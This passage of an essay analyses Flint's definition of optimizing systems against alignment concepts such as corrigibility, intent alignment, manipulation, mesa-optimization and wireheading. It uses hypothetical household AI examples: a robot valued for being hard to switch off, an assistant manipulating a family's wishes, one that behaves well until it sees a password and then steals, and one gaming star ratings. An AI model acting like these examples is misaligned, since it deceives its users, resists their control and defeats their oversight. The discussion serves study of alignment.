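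An alternative is to measure a perturbation by how often it would happen by accident. Random jolts rarely hit one particular button, so by this measure the robot is robust, and nobody has to identify the optimizer first. However, a person who reaches for the button does so deliberately. Ngo recalled that Dennett distinguished several types of perturbation, such as random and adversarial ones, and considered a system more agentic if it withstood more types. Someone could list the types a system withstands by perturbing it and watching what happens. If such a list is enough, Ngo's conclusion seems too strong, but anyone who wants a single number still has to decide how much weight to give the button.

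How to classify the use of the off switch also depends on what the system includes. If it includes the family, as Flint's approach suggests, their reaching for the button is an ordinary step under $F$, not a perturbation. A state in which they are about to press it lies outside the basin of whatever the robot was doing. If the system excludes the family, the same event is an outside disturbance that stops the robot. The satellite's thrusters posed the same problem, but here the choice affects how one thinks about safety. Shah's measure of performance increases with robustness, so a robot scores higher if nobody can switch it off, even though its owners would have good reason to prefer one they can switch off.

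### An assistant in a household

In alignment research, "inner alignment" usually means that the goal a system has learned matches the objective its designers trained it on. Shah uses the term more broadly, counting an AI as aligned with its user if the two together form an optimizing system for doing what the user wants.

Flint proposed an amendment that defines an aligned AI by its effect on an existing optimizing system. Before the AI arrives, a person trying to get something done presumably already forms such a system with their surroundings. An aligned AI makes this system converge faster or more robustly without changing its target set.

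Suppose a family usually has a home-cooked dinner on the table by seven, and it buys a robot assistant.

| What the assistant does | Shah's version | Flint's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| cooks the planned meals and has them ready by six | aligned | aligned |
| stands in a corner | aligned, because the family still gets what it wants | not aligned, because nothing becomes faster or more robust |
| serves the cheapest food, whatever the family planned | not aligned | not aligned |
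| talks the family into wanting frozen pizza and serves it | aligned with the family's new wishes | not aligned, if the target was a home-cooked dinner |

The amendment gives better answers for the idle assistant and the persuasive one. It also avoids the word "wants", which Flint's definition doesn't explain. But it assumes that the household already converges on what the family wants. Suppose the parents would like to cook but are so tired that they order takeout almost every night, even when the fridge is full. The household's target set is then takeout. An assistant that orders it an hour earlier passes Flint's test, while one that helps the parents cook fails because it changes the target set.

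The budgeting program has a similar problem. Without it, the household never converges on correct accounts, so the program gives the household a new target rather than just speeding its progress towards an old one. If the parent had been able to find the errors slowly by eye, the same program would have passed. Flint's amendment therefore suits tools that help people do what they can already do, but not tools that make something possible for the first time.

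### Where a person's intentions are

Whether the pizza-serving assistant is aligned depends on how one treats a change in the family's wishes. In 2021, Flint asked whether anyone could discover how a person's intentions will develop by examining a bounded region of the world, such as the person's left foot, head or whole body. He thinks the head plausibly contains the person's present intentions, but he considers it a very strong claim that it also contains everything relevant to how they will change.

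To put this in symbols, let $h_t$ be the state of everything inside the boundary and $w_t$ the state of everything outside. The person's present intentions are some function $g(h_t)$. One step later, the inside has become

$$h_{t+1} = F_h(h_t, w_t)$$

so the new intentions, $g(h_{t+1})$, depend on the outside as well. This wouldn't matter if intentions never changed, but Flint doesn't find that plausible. He thinks it would be a mistake to build an AI that extracts someone's intentions once and treats them as fixed forever. He would rather base the AI on whatever generates the changes.

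Flint interprets work on corrigibility in the same way. This work aims at AI systems that people can modify later, and he asks why later modification should be good. He answers that researchers implicitly believe people can slowly bring their intentions closer to what is actually good. He presents this belief as a premise of the research and doesn't claim that it is true.

Someone who locates intentions in the head could reply that its state $h_t$ determines how the person would respond to each possible $w_t$, even though it doesn't determine which $w_t$ will occur. Flint's argument doesn't exclude this reply, but such a rule alone gives an AI little guidance. It predicts different intentions after different conversations, advertisements and pieces of advice, and the AI would still need to know which of these influences to respect. An assistant that lives with the family is also the source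 of some of them.

### Explaining without steering

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) looks for a way to distinguish good counsel from manipulation in AI modeled on the human brain. One idea he considers uses Flint's broad notion of optimization. The AI would give people relevant information but would not optimize for what they end up wanting.

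Flint's definition suggests a way to check this in the household. If the family ends up wanting pizza whatever its members first thought and whatever their friends tell them, their wishes are part of the target set. If their wishes still depend on their own tastes and reasons, the assistant has probably informed them without steering them.

Byrnes thinks the idea fits human intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it. He thinks the most important use of AGI is to discover important truths and explain them to people, and he doubts that a brain-like AI could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. Good explainers notice confusion and look for a clearer way to put the point, so they are optimizing for what the listener believes. Beliefs are entangled with desires, so they are also optimizing for something related to what the listener will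 want.

In the household, an assistant might convince everyone that the fish has gone bad, whatever they believed before, which is also convergence from many starting points. Sommerhoff's directive correlation partly helps distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation, because an honest assistant would have convinced the family that the fish was fresh if it had been, whereas the assistant that promotes pizza would still have convinced them it was bad. But an assistant can also steer people by choosing which truths to mention, and some desires don't correspond to any fact that it could track. Byrnes points out that even telling someone a plain truth can change what they are trying to do. He currently guesses that manipulation and related notions have no exact definition, or at least none that helps with this problem.

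### What an AI is trying to do

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Shah couldn't restate this idea in Flint's framework, because Flint deliberately left out motivation, goals and trying. Shah counted this omission as a disadvantage.

Suppose one assistant tries to cook the soup a family asked for but ruins it because someone has put sugar in the salt jar. Another assistant cooks excellent soup but intends to empty the family's bank account once someone leaves the password where it can find it. Only the first assistant is intent-aligned, but the second gives the family a better dinner until it finds the password.

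Flint suggested that an intent-aligned AI might be like one that meets his amendment, only less robust. Or it might be one that achieves the goal in a large set of benign environments but may fail after unlikely mistakes, under unlikely conditions or near other powerful basins of attraction. The assistant with the mislabeled jar fits the second description, but so does the thief, if visible passwords are rare. An observer could expose the thief by testing it with a password in view, but would first have to guess that seeing one changes its behavior. Flint conceded that his suggestions missed the spirit of Christiano's idea, which he thought required looking inside the AI and understanding its goals, and Shah especially agreed with this concession.

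Leaving out motivation also makes it harder to say whether a system can solve a task. Shah remarks that he might be able to lock puppies in cages but wouldn't do it, so his behavior alone wouldn't show that he was capable of it. He suggests attaching a specification to each task, or asking what the system would do under other circumstances. Flint suggests an "agent schema", a function that takes a goal and returns an object built to pursue it. Shah's and Flint's suggestions both put a goal back into the description.

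### Training objectives and learned goals

Outer alignment is the match between the objective designers train a system on and what they actually want. Shah found this hard to express in Flint's framework as well. Another reader had described an AI that maximizes a proxy for human values, whose target set is the configurations where the proxy is highest. Shah objected that this seemed to build the target into the AI, when a major point of the framework was to describe only observed behavior. The difficulty made outer alignment seem less important to him, and he didn't much like the formal versions that existed elsewhere.

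A mesa-optimizer is a system that emerges from training and itself optimizes for a goal, called its mesa-objective. In 2020, Shah argued that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) needed too much data to reach human performance by learning every task separately. He concluded that if deep learning led to AGI, it would have to do so by creating a new optimizing AI that could handle many tasks. He liked that he could argue this without locating a search procedure or a mesa-objective inside the system. The argument does little to establish which target the new AI would have, and is even compatible with an AI that people could retarget with instructions.

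One reader tested this claim with a large predictive model and a separate interface that consults it. Together they might be an AGI, though neither alone would be an optimizing AI. Shah replied that he meant the whole system. He disliked the standard definition of mesa-optimization and agreed that the example didn't fit it. But he thought the example fit his own looser usage, in which running the trained model carries out some kind of reasoning.

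Wireheading, in which a system takes control of the signal that is supposed to measure its success, also stops being a special category. Shah treated it as the same risk argument applied to a strange task, "maximize the number in this register". In Flint's framework, the register is one more part of the whole system, and its contents can define a target set like any other. Shah considered this an advantage, though he expected others to disagree.

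These simplifications make it harder to diagnose a failure. Suppose the family trains its assistant with star ratings, and the assistant serves nothing but ice cream. The children may have given the ratings, so the training objective was wrong. Or the ratings may have been sensible, but every good dinner during training ended with ice cream and the assistant learned to aim for ice cream. The household converges on ice cream either way, so Flint's definition doesn't distinguish the two cases. But the family would need to change the ratings in the first case and vary the training dinners in the second.

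Wentworth's point about iterative subproblems led him to a related warning that aligning the parts of an AI that iterate may not align the whole.

### Pandemics, vacuum bubbles and AI

Kosoy argues that Flint's concept of optimization is too broad to distinguish the risks of AI from other risks. If optimization is what makes AI dangerous, the same class includes runaway global warming and pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection. It also includes vacuum collapse, a hypothetical accident in which a particle accelerator creates a bubble of lower-energy space that keeps expanding. These risks need very different solutions, and Kosoy thinks learning sets AI apart.

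A pandemic can resemble an optimizing system. In the simplest standard epidemic model, if each patient infects two others at the start, about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease. In a city of a million people, this holds whether the outbreak starts with one case or a hundred, and isolating a few patients makes little difference. Vaccinating more than half the population beforehand with a perfect vaccine would prevent the outbreak. Bacteria can evolve, but they can't study the vaccination program and plan a way around it, as a capable AI might.

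A defender of Flint could describe this difference as robustness to more kinds of perturbation. But people may not know in advance how a learning system will respond to a new obstacle, so they would have trouble listing the perturbations it can withstand. The definition's breadth causes trouble even within a single AI. One of Flint's readers imagined a program that happens to keep the average size of its network's weights within a narrow range. This meets the definition, but we can't tell from the definition whether the tendency is harmless.

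Flint applies the same broad definition to existential catastrophe. He groups pandemics, climate change and hostile AI together because each might push life on Earth out of its basin of attraction. This is a reasonable way to ask how much disturbance life can absorb, but it doesn't help anyone choose between responses such as a vaccine and an off switch.

Flint doesn't say what life's target set is, and the location of the rim depends on it. If the set includes states where only microbes survive, the rim is far away, because microbes could survive many events that would kill every human. Another reader once drew a diagram of Earth drifting out of the region of states in which humans exist, which puts the rim much closer. Neither version clearly covers a permanent tyranny, in which people survive but lose most of what they value.

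Flint also argues that optimizing systems deserve special attention among AI systems because of their potential to reshape the world. Eric Drexler had proposed thinking about AI as a collection of services, many of which are not goal-directed agents. *The ground of optimization* summarizes his view as holding that agents are a tiny fraction of possible designs and that the most economically important AI systems of the time weren't agents. Flint adds optimizing systems to this taxonomy as a class between agents and AI systems in general. One reader asked whether thermostats would then have to count as AI, since almost any control system meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

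Shah's problem with accounting software also applies to Drexler's services. Flint's face-recognizing network doesn't optimize on its own. But if a police force connects it to street cameras and sends officers wherever it reports a match, the network, cameras and officers together can find a suspect from many starting points and despite many attempts to hide. The network hasn't changed, but it is now part of an optimizing system, so we can't tell whether the network deserves Flint's special attention by inspecting it alone.
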